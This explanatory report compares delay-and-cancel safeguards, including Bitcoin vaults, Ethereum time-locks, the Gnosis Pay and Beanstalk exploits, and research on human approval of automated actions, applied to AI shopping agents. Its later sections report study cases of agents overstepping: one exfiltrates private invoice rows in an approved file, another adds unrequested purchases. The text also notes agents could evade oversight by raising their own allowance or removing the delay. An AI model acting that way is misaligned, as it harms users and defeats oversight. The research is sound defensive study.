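Swambo, Hommel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* that a thief can take coins without requesting a withdrawal himself. He can steal the keys to the everyday wallet that receives withdrawals, wait for the owner to make one, and take the coins when the lock expires. They recommend splitting the money across many vaults and opening them at a limited rate. If an owner split ten bitcoin evenly across ten vaults and opened one a month, the thief could take one bitcoin before she noticed.

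### When the thief has both keys

*Bitcoin Covenants* (Möser, Eyal and Sirer, 2016) proposed a vault that offers some protection even if a thief has both the spending key and the recovery key. Its example uses a lock of 100 blocks, or about 17 hours. Recovery restarts the lock and sends the coins to a new waiting stage with the same rules, rather than to a final safe address. A thief with both keys can also use recovery to redirect the coins to himself, but the owner can then cancel again, so neither can complete a withdrawal.

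If the owner waits until each lock has almost expired before cancelling, she has to act about every 17 hours, or about 525 times a year. A lock of 1,000 blocks would cut that to about 53 times a year. Möser and colleagues note that a long lock makes it cheap for the owner to keep blocking the thief.

The thief can still blackmail the owner by offering to stop in return for a share of the coins, but he has to contact her to do that, which gives investigators a lead. The researchers expect this to make stealing keys less attractive. The owner is still badly off, because she keeps her coins but can't spend them.

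### Vaults under today's rules

The 2016 design needs an instruction that Bitcoin's scripting language doesn't have. Swambo and colleagues get a similar effect by signing transactions in advance. The owner's devices create a new key, use it to sign a withdrawal request and a matching recovery transaction, and then delete it. With the key gone, the coins at its address can move only through those two transactions.

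The signed recovery transaction lets the owner sweep the coins without fetching the recovery wallet's keys, which can stay offline in several locations. She needs those keys only later, to spend the recovered coins.

This makes the stored transactions almost as important as keys. A thief who copies one can start a withdrawal early, but the coins would go to the owner's everyday wallet. If the owner loses every copy, she loses the coins for good, so Swambo and colleagues prioritize backups over secrecy. The owner also has to trust that the key has been deleted. Swambo and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from several devices, so that the scheme works as long as at least one device deletes its key.

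*BIP 345* (O'Beirne and Sanders, 2023) lists further drawbacks. The owner has to fix the amounts in advance and repeat the setup for each new deposit, and anyone who sends coins to an old vault address loses them. It also mentions Revault, a project that imitates vaults by requiring signatures from a large group. In principle, one signer who refuses to approve any other transaction has the same effect as deleting the key.

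Swambo's later thesis, *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023), describes vault prototypes by Hommel and by Bishop. In *Technical Evaluation of Selected Bitcoin Consensus Changes*, the developer jonasnick lists similar drawbacks and concludes that it is "no wonder" nobody has built a pre-signed vault. The prototypes are counterexamples, but his conclusion is consistent with the lack of evidence that ordinary owners use such vaults.

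### The changes Bitcoin would need

O'Beirne and Sanders proposed adding two instructions to Bitcoin, OP_VAULT and OP_VAULT_RECOVER, so that the network would enforce the delay and the recovery address. An owner could make many deposits to one vault, withdraw part of the balance while the rest stayed protected, and choose the destination when requesting a withdrawal. In the proposal's example, the delay is one day and software on the owner's phone watches the blockchain.

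A delay could also protect an owner from physical threats. With a week's delay on withdrawals and a longer lock on recovered coins, she could prove to a robber that she couldn't hand over the money that day.

In *Withdrawing OP_VAULT (BIP-345)* (May 2025), O'Beirne said that a more general instruction, OP_CHECKCONTRACTVERIFY (CCV), had essentially replaced OP_VAULT. CCV checks that coins leaving one address go to another with the required rules, which is enough to build the same vaults. A third proposal, OP_CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY (CTV), lets coins move only in a transaction that matches a template. It removes the need to delete keys, but the owner must still fix the amounts in advance.

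Bitcoin had not adopted any of these changes when Wang compared them in 2026, and pre-signed transactions remained the most practical way to build a vault. The official list of proposals marks OP_VAULT as closed and names CCV as its proposed replacement. A forum post, *Bitcoin Inqusition 29.2*, reports trial CTV transactions on a test network. Developers have been testing covenants since about 2016, when CoinDesk's *Stolen Bitcoin?* reported similar trials at the company Blockstream.

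Ethereum's contracts can already impose delays like this, but Bitcoin needs broad agreement to change its rules, and a botched upgrade could split the network. In jonasnick's view, the benefits of CTV alone don't justify that risk, partly because few people may use the vaults it would allow.

### A watcher that knows what to expect

Swambo and colleagues call the watcher a watchtower. It runs several Bitcoin nodes, which are computers that check transactions for themselves, and monitors the owner's vaults around the clock for withdrawal requests. A simple watchtower only notifies the owner, while a more capable one stores the recovery transactions and can send them itself.

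An automatic watcher needs to know which withdrawals the owner intends so that it can recognise unauthorised ones. She sends it an authenticated message before each withdrawal, and it treats any other request as an attack. If she says nothing, the watcher cancels the withdrawal instead of letting it proceed, so her silence has the same effect as it would with a blocking prompt. The money moves without her consent only if the watcher fails.

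A watcher is more useful if it can check the destination. In the CTV and pre-signed vaults that Wang describes, a thief's request can look the same as the owner's until the final payment. A CCV vault can include the destination in the request, so the watcher can compare it with a list of approved addresses. But an owner who wants to change the destination has to recover the coins and start again.

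An owner can hire an outside watcher without letting it steal her coins. If the watcher holds only a recovery transaction, the worst it can do with it is send the coins to her own recovery address. The watcher could also take a bribe to ignore a theft, so Swambo and colleagues suggest hiring several watchers that don't know about each other, though each would learn something about her finances. O'Beirne and Sanders describe a more private option in which the owner gives the watcher an imprecise filter that matches her coins and some belonging to other people. The watcher alerts her to every match, and she ignores the false alarms.

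In jonasnick's view, an owner who needs watchers anyway could have them approve payments instead. Every payment would then need signatures from the owner and all the watchers, with an offline key as a backup.

| | Vault | Watchers that approve |
|---|---|---|
| Every watcher is offline | A thief's withdrawal goes through | Nobody can pay without the offline key |
| Watchers needed to stop a thief | One, online before the lock expires | One, which can be offline |
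| A genuine payment | Waits for the lock | Goes through at once |
| Adding a watcher | The owner gives it the recovery transaction | The owner moves the coins to a new address |

The approval design is faster as long as every watcher is working. A vault suits an owner who can wait and can't rely on every watcher to be working. Both designs fail if the attacker controls every watcher.

### If the watcher is offline or cut off

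A thief who knows that the watcher is down can request a withdrawal then, so an average uptime of 99% doesn't mean that it will catch 99% of thefts. Power cuts and software crashes can take a watcher offline. A watcher that is running can also miss a withdrawal during an eclipse attack, in which the attacker makes a node connect only to computers he controls and hides the real state of the network from it.

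Swambo and colleagues recommend running several nodes with different hardware, operating systems and network connections, because only one has to see the request and respond. They also recommend having more than one way to reach the owner, since a watcher that can only send alerts won't help if they all go to an email account the thief controls. She shouldn't keep the only copy of the recovery transaction on the laptop that holds her spending key, because malware could delete it.

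*Timewarp, Miners Harvesting and Vaults*, another forum post, suggests that a watcher could react automatically if new blocks arrive unusually slowly, which may indicate an eclipse attack. A program that normally receives about 144 blocks a day should at least alert the owner if it receives only 20. Sweeping the vault immediately would be riskier, because a bad internet connection could trigger an expensive false alarm.

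### If fees rise or someone blocks the recovery

A recovery transaction rescues the coins only if a miner includes it in a block before the thief's withdrawal. Miners generally prefer transactions that pay more for the space they use. Suppose the owner signed a recovery transaction in advance that takes up 133 virtual bytes (the unit of block space) and pays 5 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) for each, a total fee of 665 satoshis. If demand pushes the going rate to 60 satoshis per virtual byte, she would need to pay nearly 8,000, and the transaction she signed might stay unconfirmed until the lock expires.

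The better designs let the owner or the watcher add money for fees when they send the recovery transaction. That requires a separate wallet, which the owner also has to protect and keep funded.

A thief can also try to block the recovery. *Bitcoin Vault Covenants*, a research website that tested vault designs on a private test network, describes one such attack on CTV vaults. The thief attaches 25 low-fee transactions to the pending withdrawal, which reaches a limit in Bitcoin's main software, so other computers refuse to pass on the recovery. The site puts the cost of the attack at less than 0.05% of the vault's balance. O'Beirne and Sanders tried to prevent a related attack by requiring that the owner always be able to replace a recovery with a version that pays a higher fee.

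Miners could deliberately leave the recovery transaction out of their blocks, perhaps because the thief bribes them. A 24-hour lock makes this difficult. If miners with 10% of the network's computing power refuse the bribe, the chance that they find none of the roughly 144 blocks mined in that time is about one in four million. With a one-hour lock, or about six blocks, the chance is 53%. These figures assume that the other miners accept the honest miners' blocks, but a colluding majority might reject them.

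### If the thief makes too many requests

Vaults that allow partial withdrawals have another weakness. A thief with the spending key can split the balance into many small withdrawals, forcing the watcher to pay for many recoveries.

Suppose a CCV vault holds 0.5 bitcoin, the watcher has 0.01 bitcoin for fees, and the fee rate is 50 satoshis per virtual byte. *Bitcoin Vault Covenants* measures a recovery at 122 virtual bytes, so each one costs 6,100 satoshis and the watcher can afford 163. If the thief splits the vault into 400 equal pieces, the watcher rescues 163 and the thief collects the other 237, worth almost 0.3 bitcoin. He pays only about 0.03 bitcoin in fees to split the vault.

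A good watcher would sweep all the other funds the stolen key can reach, as Anthony Towns recommends in *OP_VAULT comments* (2024), instead of rescuing the pieces one at a time while the thief carried on splitting. The thief would then have to split the vault very quickly. *The Cost of Custody* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, finds that a single block has room for 6,172 splits of a CCV vault or 3,427 of an OP_VAULT one. The watcher can combine recoveries to save on fees, and the owner can add fee money during the 24 hours if she sees the alert.

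The post that Towns was answering proposed a minimum number of blocks between withdrawals. Without that limit, its author doubted that vaults holding less than 0.3 bitcoin added any protection, because a thief could split the funds into pieces too small to be worth rescuing. That may be too pessimistic. By the website's measurements, each CCV split takes 162 virtual bytes and each recovery takes 122, so making every piece uneconomical to rescue would cost the thief about a third more in fees than the vault holds. He is more likely to profit if the watcher runs out of money for fees.

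### If someone keeps cancelling

Strangers can also use recovery to harass the owner. In the CCV vault that *Bitcoin Vault Covenants* tested, anyone who knows the vault's details can start a recovery without a key. This helps an owner who has lost her keys, but a stranger can also wait for each genuine withdrawal and sweep it to her recovery address. The stranger gains nothing and pays only a small fee, while the owner has to fetch her recovery keys and set up the vault again each time.

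OP_VAULT would have let the owner require a separate key to start a recovery. Strangers could not have started one, but anyone who stole the key could still have used it to disrupt the owner's withdrawals. *The Cost of Custody* concludes that no vault can let anyone start a recovery and also prevent this kind of disruption.

The same choice arises with shopping agents on a smaller scale. If the buyer, her sister and two monitoring programs can all cancel an order, one of them is more likely to catch a mistake, but a single faulty program can stop every purchase. Wrongly canceling an order for a $180 pump is mostly a nuisance, because she can usually order it again. It matters more for a plane ticket whose price has gone up in the meantime.

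### If the owner loses the recovery key

If an owner loses a key that only starts a recovery, she can still make normal withdrawals, but she can't stop a thief. O'Beirne and Sanders think losing this key is worse than having it stolen, because a thief can only use it to send coins to the owner's recovery address. They suggest writing the key down on paper and keeping several copies.

Losing the key that spends coins from the recovery address is more dangerous. The watcher can still move the coins out of the thief's reach, but the owner can't reach them either. She may not discover the loss until an emergency, because she never otherwise uses that key. Swambo and colleagues' protocol includes health checks for the devices that hold it. O'Beirne and Sanders suggest adding an easier recovery method that becomes available only after a longer delay, in case the owner makes the first one too hard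 for herself to use.

### What a phone notice lacks

A program can watch a Bitcoin vault while the owner sleeps because it only has to check whether she announced the withdrawal. It's harder for a program to check an agent's purchase if, for example, she asked for a washing-machine pump without naming a shop. The program could still check the payee against an approved list, as long as the agent can't edit that list or announce its own purchases.

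Like a cancel button, an automatic watcher wouldn't help an owner whom a scammer has deceived, because she would announce the withdrawal herself.

Cancelling an Amazon order also depends on the shop, which has to stop the parcel and return the money. A vault's recovery moves the coins to an address the owner chose in advance, so the thief can't refuse it or charge a fee for it. But recovery can require the owner to visit a safe-deposit box and set up a new vault, which is far too much trouble for returning unwanted headphones.

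For agent purchases, a vault would work better as a savings account than as a way to pay shops, because few shops would wait 24 hours for their money. The owner could move $300 a week from the vault to a wallet the agent controls. The agent could then pay immediately, and a mistake or a stolen agent key would cost the owner at most what was in that wallet.

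## Time delays in Ethereum contracts and wallets

On Ethereum, smart contracts can enforce delays like those of a Bitcoin vault. These programs can hold money and release it only when the conditions in their code are met. Developers have built time-locks into personal wallets and into the contracts that govern large lending and currency systems.

### How the queue works

OpenZeppelin, a company that audits contracts and publishes standard code for them, offers a time-lock called TimelockController. According to OpenZeppelin's documentation, only an account with the proposer role can schedule an operation, such as a payment, and only one with the canceller role can cancel it. Scheduling an operation starts a timer that can't be shorter than a set minimum. When the timer runs out, an executor can carry out the operation, and the owner can let anyone act as executor. A canceller can remove the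 operation until someone executes it, even after the timer runs out.

Suppose the buyer of the washing-machine pump gives her agent the proposer role and gives herself and her sister the canceller role. At 11:40 p.m. on Monday, the agent schedules a $180 payment with a 12-hour delay. Either sister can cancel it on Tuesday morning. If the shop raises its price to $195 at 9 a.m., the agent has to schedule a new payment with a new 12-hour delay, because the contract identifies each operation by a code computed from the operation's contents.

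A contract acts only when somebody sends it a transaction, so the payment doesn't go out by itself at 11:40 a.m. If the agent has crashed, the payment stays ready, and someone could execute it weeks later, when the buyer has already found another pump. Compound, a lending system on Ethereum, avoids this with an expiry date. *Compound v2 proposal execution and timelock* (cursedid0l) describes a delay of between 2 and 30 days, after which a queued action expires if nobody executes it within the next 14 days. For a purchase, an expiry window of a few hours would be more sensible.

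TimelockController prevents an agent from getting around the delay by shortening it, because any change to the minimum delay must go through the same queue. If the agent tried to cut the delay from 12 hours to one minute, the buyer would have 12 hours to cancel the change.

### Why Argent stopped delaying transfers

Argent, a wallet app for Ethereum, once blocked for 24 hours any transfer above the owner's daily limit, so that the owner could approve or cancel it (Wright, 2024, *Argent's 10 Security Secrets (& 2 bonus treats)*). The limit didn't apply to addresses the owner had marked as trusted. Wright doesn't say what happened if the owner neither approved nor cancelled a transfer, but the fixed length of the block suggests that it could then go ahead.

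Argent later replaced this with a blocking prompt. Under the new design, transfers to trusted addresses go through at once, and any other transfer needs approval from the owner's "guardians", which can be friends, separate devices or an automated check by phone and email. *Argent Vault* (Lesuisse, 2025) gives three reasons for the change. The post is probably from 2021 despite its 2025 date, since it treats the 2021 sale of a digital artwork for $69 million as recent.

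One reason was that a daily limit in dollars needed a price feed on the blockchain for every asset, and some assets, including digital artworks, had none. The limit also added a lot to transaction fees because the contract had to store and update a running total. As fees rose, customers made fewer transfers, mostly to a few familiar addresses, so a list of trusted addresses covered most of their transfers.

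Lesuisse doesn't suggest that owners missed their notices or that thieves waited out the 24 hours, so the change is weak evidence against cancellation windows for shopping. A $180 order is already priced in dollars, and a card company can keep a running total for almost nothing.

Argent kept its delays for changes to the wallet's security settings and lengthened some of them. The delay lengths below come from Lesuisse and from Argent's *A new era for crypto security*.

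| Change | Wait |
|---|---|
| Trust a new address | 36 hours |
| Change guardians, after the first | 36 hours |
| Recover the wallet on a new phone | 48 hours |
| Argent adds an app to its own trusted list | 1 week |
| Argent removes an app from that list | None |

India's proposed whitelist lacked the safeguard of a waiting period before a new address is trusted. If a shopping agent used this safeguard, the buyer would wait once per shop instead of once per order. This works for a weekly grocery order but not for a discontinued pump from a shop she will never use again.

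Argent also offered "trusted sessions" for busy periods. The guardians approved a temporary key, which could then make any transaction without them for an hour, three hours or a year. A one-hour session would suit an agent buying party supplies while its user is at her desk, but a year-long one would let a misled agent keep spending for up to a year. The wallet app is still available to existing customers but, according to Argent's App Store listing, no longer accepts new accounts.

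### When an attacker can start again

Argent's recovery process also had a cancellation window, and in June 2020 researchers found a way to abuse it. A customer who lost her phone could ask her guardians to make a new phone the wallet's owner. The change took effect after 36 hours unless the existing owner cancelled it, so a customer could keep her wallet even if her guardians betrayed her.

Argent's wallet contract required signatures from half of a wallet's guardians, rounded up, to start a recovery. A wallet with no guardians therefore needed no signatures, so a stranger could start a recovery and take over the wallet 36 hours later. OpenZeppelin's *Argent vulnerability report* (2020) says that Argent would have texted and emailed the owner, asking her to cancel the recovery.

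Cancelling would not have ended the attack, because the attacker could start another recovery as soon as the owner cancelled. The contract locked the wallet during each recovery, so she couldn't move her money or add a guardian. She would have had to cancel and then add a guardian before the attacker's next attempt, which OpenZeppelin thought only technically skilled users could manage. An attacker could also wait for a busy period, when getting the cancellation into a block would be slow and expensive.

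Repeated cancelling helped the owner of the 2016 Bitcoin vault keep a thief out, but at Argent repetition would have let an attacker freeze the owner's money.

Three days after OpenZeppelin reported the flaw to Argent, only 13 of the 329 wallets it counted as being at immediate risk had added a guardian. This is weak evidence of how people would respond to a notice of an actual attack, because Argent began contacting owners privately only on the second day and just 74 of the wallets held anything. Argent itself counted 61 wallets at risk and reported no lost assets (Lesuisse, 2025, *Argent bug bounty awarded to OpenZeppelin (vulnerability fixed)*). It fixed the contract on 19 June, a week after OpenZeppelin's report.

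A shopping agent could cause a milder version of this problem without any attacker. If its software treats a cancelled order as a failed one, it may queue the same pump again five minutes later, and the buyer would have to keep cancelling it. A cancellation should therefore block that item from that shop until the buyer lifts the block.

### Gnosis Pay's three-minute delay

Many Ethereum users keep their money in a Safe, a type of smart-contract account that can require several owners to sign. Owners can attach modules, which are extra contracts with permission to act on the account. Gnosis Guild's Zodiac set of modules includes a Delay module, which sits between another module and the Safe. It holds each transaction for a cooldown period before anyone can execute it. The owner can also set an expiry, which must come at least 60 seconds after the cooldown ends, according to the module's code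 on Gnosisscan.

The module runs transactions strictly in order, which makes it awkward to cancel just one. Each transaction has a number, and the owner cancels it by moving a counter past that number. Suppose an agent has queued a pump as number 7, a $900 television as number 8 and printer ink as number 9. If the owner moves the counter to 9 to cancel the television, she also cancels the pump. To keep the pump, she has to wait until that purchase goes through and then skip the television before anyone executes it. A shopping app would need to let her cancel one order without affecting the others.

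A Safe's owner can also remove a module, and *[Discussion] Self-locked assets for individuals*, a post on Safe's forum, notes that this would let her bypass her own delay. The post proposes adding a guard, a contract that checks every transaction before the Safe carries it out. Optimism's *Timelock guard* describes a working one, with a visible queue and a cancellation threshold that changes over time. A single hostile owner couldn't block an account forever if each cancellation raised the number of owners who must agree to the next one. For an agent's purchases, the simpler module may be enough, provided the agent doesn't have the owner's key.

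Gnosis Pay, which issues a Visa card that spends from a Safe, used the Delay module for a different purpose, to stop customers from withdrawing money they have already spent. When a customer pays €40 at a supermarket, the shop gets its approval before the money leaves her account on the blockchain. If she emptied the account in between, Gnosis Pay couldn't collect the payment it had approved. According to Gnosis Pay's technical guide, every transaction she starts herself waits three minutes, by which time the card payment has settled. Gnosis Pay also pauses the card while such a transaction is pending, so she can't spend money that is about to leave.

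The three-minute delay protects the card business rather than the customer, because it gives a card payment time to settle but is too short for most people to see a notice, decide that something is wrong and cancel.

### The Gnosis Pay theft of June 2026

On 1 June 2026, thieves took about $1.5 million from Gnosis Pay customers by adding forged withdrawals to the customers' queues. In *Post-Mortem*, Youngman (2026) traces the theft to the way the Delay module and a related one checked signatures. The module sent a query to another contract, which either returned a code meaning "valid" or failed. The module checked only the code, not whether the query had failed. The thieves wrote a contract that deliberately failed while still returning the code for "valid", so the module accepted their withdrawals as the customers' own. The bug had been present since October 2023.

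The forged withdrawals then had to wait like any others. *GnosisPay Incident Analysis* (2026), by the security firm CertiK, reports that the thieves queued a withdrawal at 05:26 and executed one at 05:57. Youngman writes that monitoring flagged the first large unauthorised transfer at 06:17 UTC. If CertiK's times are also in UTC, the alarm came 51 minutes after a forged withdrawal entered a queue and 20 minutes after money started to leave.

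The alarm that Youngman describes went off after a transfer, not when a withdrawal was queued. A program that compared each queued withdrawal with customers' requests in the app could have raised the alarm earlier, as an automatic watcher does for a Bitcoin vault. CertiK's timeline suggests that such a program might have had about half an hour, although the official delay was three minutes.

A customer who noticed the forged withdrawal might still have been unable to stop it. According to Gnosis Pay's guide, customers control their accounts through the Delay module. If skipping a queued entry also requires an instruction from the account, that instruction would have had to wait in the queue behind the withdrawal.

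The company's ability to act outside the queue limited the damage. It identified the cause by 08:06 UTC, took card services offline, and gave the thieves' addresses to the issuers of the stablecoins. The validators who run the bridge that carries assets to and from the Gnosis network paused it. About $300,000 more ended up in accounts that nobody could access. The theft and the lost access together affected 5,281 wallets with balances of at least $1, for an average of about $340 each. Gnosis covered the losses and restored service to 99% of users by 6 June. Gnosis Pay's *Withdraw funds from Safe* still describes the three-minute delay, although the company has since rebuilt the product.

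### Spending controls for AI agents

Several wallet companies now document controls on an AI agent's spending, but the main ones resemble Argent's later design more than its 24-hour delay. In MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, the owner caps how much can leave the agent's wallet in any 24 hours and must use two-factor authentication to approve any payment that would exceed the cap.

Cobo's *Spend limits* describes a similar threshold. The wallet holds transfers above it for the owner to review, and the agent receives a message that approval is pending. Cobo can also limit spending over the previous hour, day, week or month, counting back from each payment. With a $300 daily limit, an agent that spends $200 at 11 p.m. can't spend another $150 at 1 a.m., although it could if the limit reset at midnight.

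Safe's *Agent with spending limit* gives developers code for an allowance that an agent can spend without asking. Developers can already set up these features, but none is a delay-and-cancel window. The forum post about self-locked assets is only a request.

A developer could combine the existing parts in a Safe that holds, for example, $1,000 and gives the agent an allowance of $100 a week for immediate purchases. Anything larger would go through the Delay module and wait 12 hours, and the buyer would get a notice on their phone. The agent must not be able to raise its own allowance or remove the module, or it could avoid the delay. Each queued purchase would also need two transactions, one to schedule it and one to execute it, so fees could make the arrangement too expensive for a $12 order.

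### Beanstalk's day of warning

Beanstalk was a system on Ethereum that issued a stablecoin and let its depositors vote on changes to its code. On 17 April 2022, at about 12:24 UTC, an attacker used this voting system to drain its funds. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by the development team Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million of users' non-Beanstalk assets. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the total loss at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at $76 million. The larger figure probably includes the value that Beanstalk's own tokens lost.

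The attacker deposited enough to submit a proposal that would send Beanstalk's assets to him. An emergency procedure allowed a proposal to take effect after 24 hours if it had overwhelming support. He waited 24 hours, then took out a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction. He used the borrowed money to buy about 70% of the votes, passed his proposal, took the assets and repaid the loan.

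The proposal was public for the whole day but easy to overlook. The attacker submitted two proposals, one of which offered $250,000 to a Ukrainian charity. He gave the harmful code a name that suggested it belonged to the other proposal. The charity proposal also referred to an address that had no code yet, so readers could not have checked what it would do. Until the last moment, neither proposal had the votes to pass.

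A time-lock is supposed to give users who disagree with a scheduled change time to withdraw their money or ask the cancellers to stop it, according to OpenZeppelin's documentation. Beanstalk's one-day wait came before the deciding vote, so once the attacker had the votes, no one had time to withdraw.

Compound puts its delay after the vote. According to its documentation, a successful proposal spends two days in the Timelock before anyone can carry it out, so users can still leave after learning that it has passed. Compound also counts only the votes that people held when voting started, so a loan taken out for a single transaction during voting would not add any votes.

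Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Beanstalk's auditor, Omniscia, said the code the attacker exploited differed from the code it had reviewed. Beanstalk's developers disputed this.

A shopping agent could make the same mistake with timing. Suppose it sends a notice for a $180 pump and waits two hours, then finds that the shop has added a $60 delivery fee. If it pays the $240 without another notice, the buyer has had no chance to review the new total and cancel. The window should start only when the shop, item and total price are fixed, and any change to them should restart it.

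### Compound's slow repair

Compound's delay worked as designed in 2021, when it held up the repair of a costly mistake. The delay dated from 2019, when OpenZeppelin (2019) reviewed a new contract that queued every change for at least two days. In April 2021, a proposal on the governance site Tally (2021) included a two-day wait before each vote, so that developers could check new code for errors, and a three-day voting period. With those settings, no change could take effect in less than a week.

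At the end of September 2021, an upgrade changed how Compound distributed COMP, the token that gives its holders votes. The new code contained an error that let some users claim far more COMP than they were owed. The error put about 280,000 COMP, then worth roughly $80 million, at risk. The upgrade had gone through the full review, vote and delay without anyone stopping it.

Developers found the error soon after the payments began, but nobody could stop the payments. A repair had to go through the same week-long process as any other change, and users could still claim the tokens during that time. On 3 October, someone called a function open to anyone that moved about 200,000 more COMP into the faulty contract. Compound could have protected those tokens if it had had a quicker way to stop payments.

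Shortening the delay for every change would have been risky, since a malicious proposal would also have taken effect sooner. A safer exception is an emergency power that can stop payments but can't send money. For example, any guardian of an Argent wallet could lock it for five days if its owner lost her phone, and any guardian could unlock it. Someone could abuse such a power to freeze an honest user's money, but a freeze is easier to undo than a payment to a thief.

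When an agent makes purchases, delaying changes is most dangerous for repeated orders. Suppose a man asks for one lunch delivery a week and the agent sets up one a day. If any change to a standing order has to wait three days, he gets three more lunches after noticing the mistake. He should be able to pause the deliveries at once, even if the new schedule still has to wait.

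## Experiments on approving versus vetoing automated actions

A contract can enforce a delay, but the buyer gains from it only if she is better at cancelling bad purchases than at refusing to approve them. Engineers have studied the choice between approval and veto in cockpits and drone control stations for decades. Under management by consent, the machine acts only if a person agrees, as with a blocking prompt. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, as with a delay-and-cancel window.

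### Neighbours on a ten-level scale

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives the version that later researchers usually cite. At level 1 the person does everything without help, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts while ignoring the person. Level 5 is consent, where the computer acts only if the person approves, and level 6 is exception, where it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time.

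| Level | What the computer does | Equivalent for a shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends a pump and leaves the user to buy it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Blocking prompt |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Delay-and-cancel window |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Buys the pump and sends a receipt |

Amazon's Auto Buy falls between levels 6 and 7, because Amazon orders first and the customer can still cancel. The scale ranks how much the computer does by itself, not how safe the result is. It also puts a ten-second veto and a ten-hour one on the same level, although a customer who is asleep would miss the first and could wake up in time to use the second.

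Parasuraman and colleagues added that a system can have one level of automation for gathering and analysing information and another for choosing an action and carrying it out. A shopping agent might search a thousand shops unaided and still need approval to pay. The buyer then judges an order that depends on earlier steps she never saw. If the agent wrongly discarded the best shop, neither a confirmation prompt nor a cancellation notice is likely to reveal the mistake.

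### Drone operators did better when asked

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) provides the most direct comparison of management by consent and management by exception. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets, using both of these modes and manual control. For one group the computer's suggestions were always right, and for another they were right 95% of the time. The researchers didn't tell participants how reliable the suggestions were.

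Operators performed clearly better with management by consent than with either alternative, perhaps because it spared them much of the manual work but still made them look at each suggestion. The results for workload, trust and awareness of the situation were less clear, because they also depended on the number of drones and the reliability of the suggestions.

This is weak evidence in favour of the prompt, because the experiment had only twelve participants and only some of them saw any wrong suggestions. The operators were also at their controls throughout, so they answered requests for consent quickly. The experiment didn't test what happens when the person has gone to bed, which is when the two designs differ most for a shopper.

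### What pilots missed

Asking for consent doesn't ensure that the person notices a problem. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while air traffic controllers sent them instructions. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automated systems carried out a sound instruction inappropriately.

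The pilots often missed the conflict and so let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the fault was in how the automation carried out the instruction, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

Shopping agents can also do more than their users expect. Suppose a man asks for a coffee grinder and the agent adds a $15 monthly bean subscription that lowers the grinder's price. If he checks only that the grinder is the right one, he may approve the order without noticing the subscription. He could miss it in a cancellation notice too. Olson and Sarter found that approval failed, but they tested only consent, so their results don't show that a veto would have worked better.

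The findings on time pressure are more encouraging for cancellation windows. The pilots had to decide while flying, whereas a shopper with eight hours to cancel can look up the subscription when she has time. A longer window doesn't ensure that she will, but it removes one reason she might miss the problem.

### When the veto lasts seconds

Management by exception can lead to automation bias, a tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, Cummings (2004) argues that time pressure can make this bias worse. In a later MIT simulation in which one person supervised four drones, operators working by exception showed signs of it.

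The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has one mode in which operators approve each launch and another in which it fires unless they stop it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to the British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage it.

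These deaths are a warning about short decision times, but they don't show that approval is safer than a veto. A crew that believes the label on its screen will approve a launch as readily as it will let one proceed. The crew lacked time to get an independent second opinion. A shopper could get one if the window is long enough for her to search for the shop's name herself rather than ask the agent that chose it.

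### How people answer software agents

Recent studies of AI agents measure how often people refuse a bad request. In the largest, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But about 83% of testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it, so most of the failures can't have come from answering dozens of prompts. The testers were also working in a test environment, not on their own projects, and may have seen no reason to worry about damage. Anthropic published the result to support its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.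 People caught only six commands that the check missed.

Poor information probably explains some of the early mistakes. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor "report.csv". The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, but the agent has filled the file with the raw invoice rows the user wanted to keep private. Similarly, a shopper who had ruled out subscriptions couldn't tell from a notice reading "Coffee, $12" that $12 was the price of the first box in a subscription.

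Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of better information by giving each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
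| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last step, from the log to the summary of consequences, could be due to chance, because the plausible range after adjustment ran from about 20 points fewer bad approvals to 4 points more. The researchers call their analysis exploratory because they hadn't registered it in advance.

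A cancellation notice could carry the same summary, starting with the buyer's own words ("You said: no subscriptions"). A window lasting hours leaves plenty of time for half a minute of reading, but buyers may not spend that long on the notice because, unlike the volunteers, they can proceed without answering.

### Small purchases nobody requested

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied a setting closer to shopping. The study analysed data from 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, including a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass.

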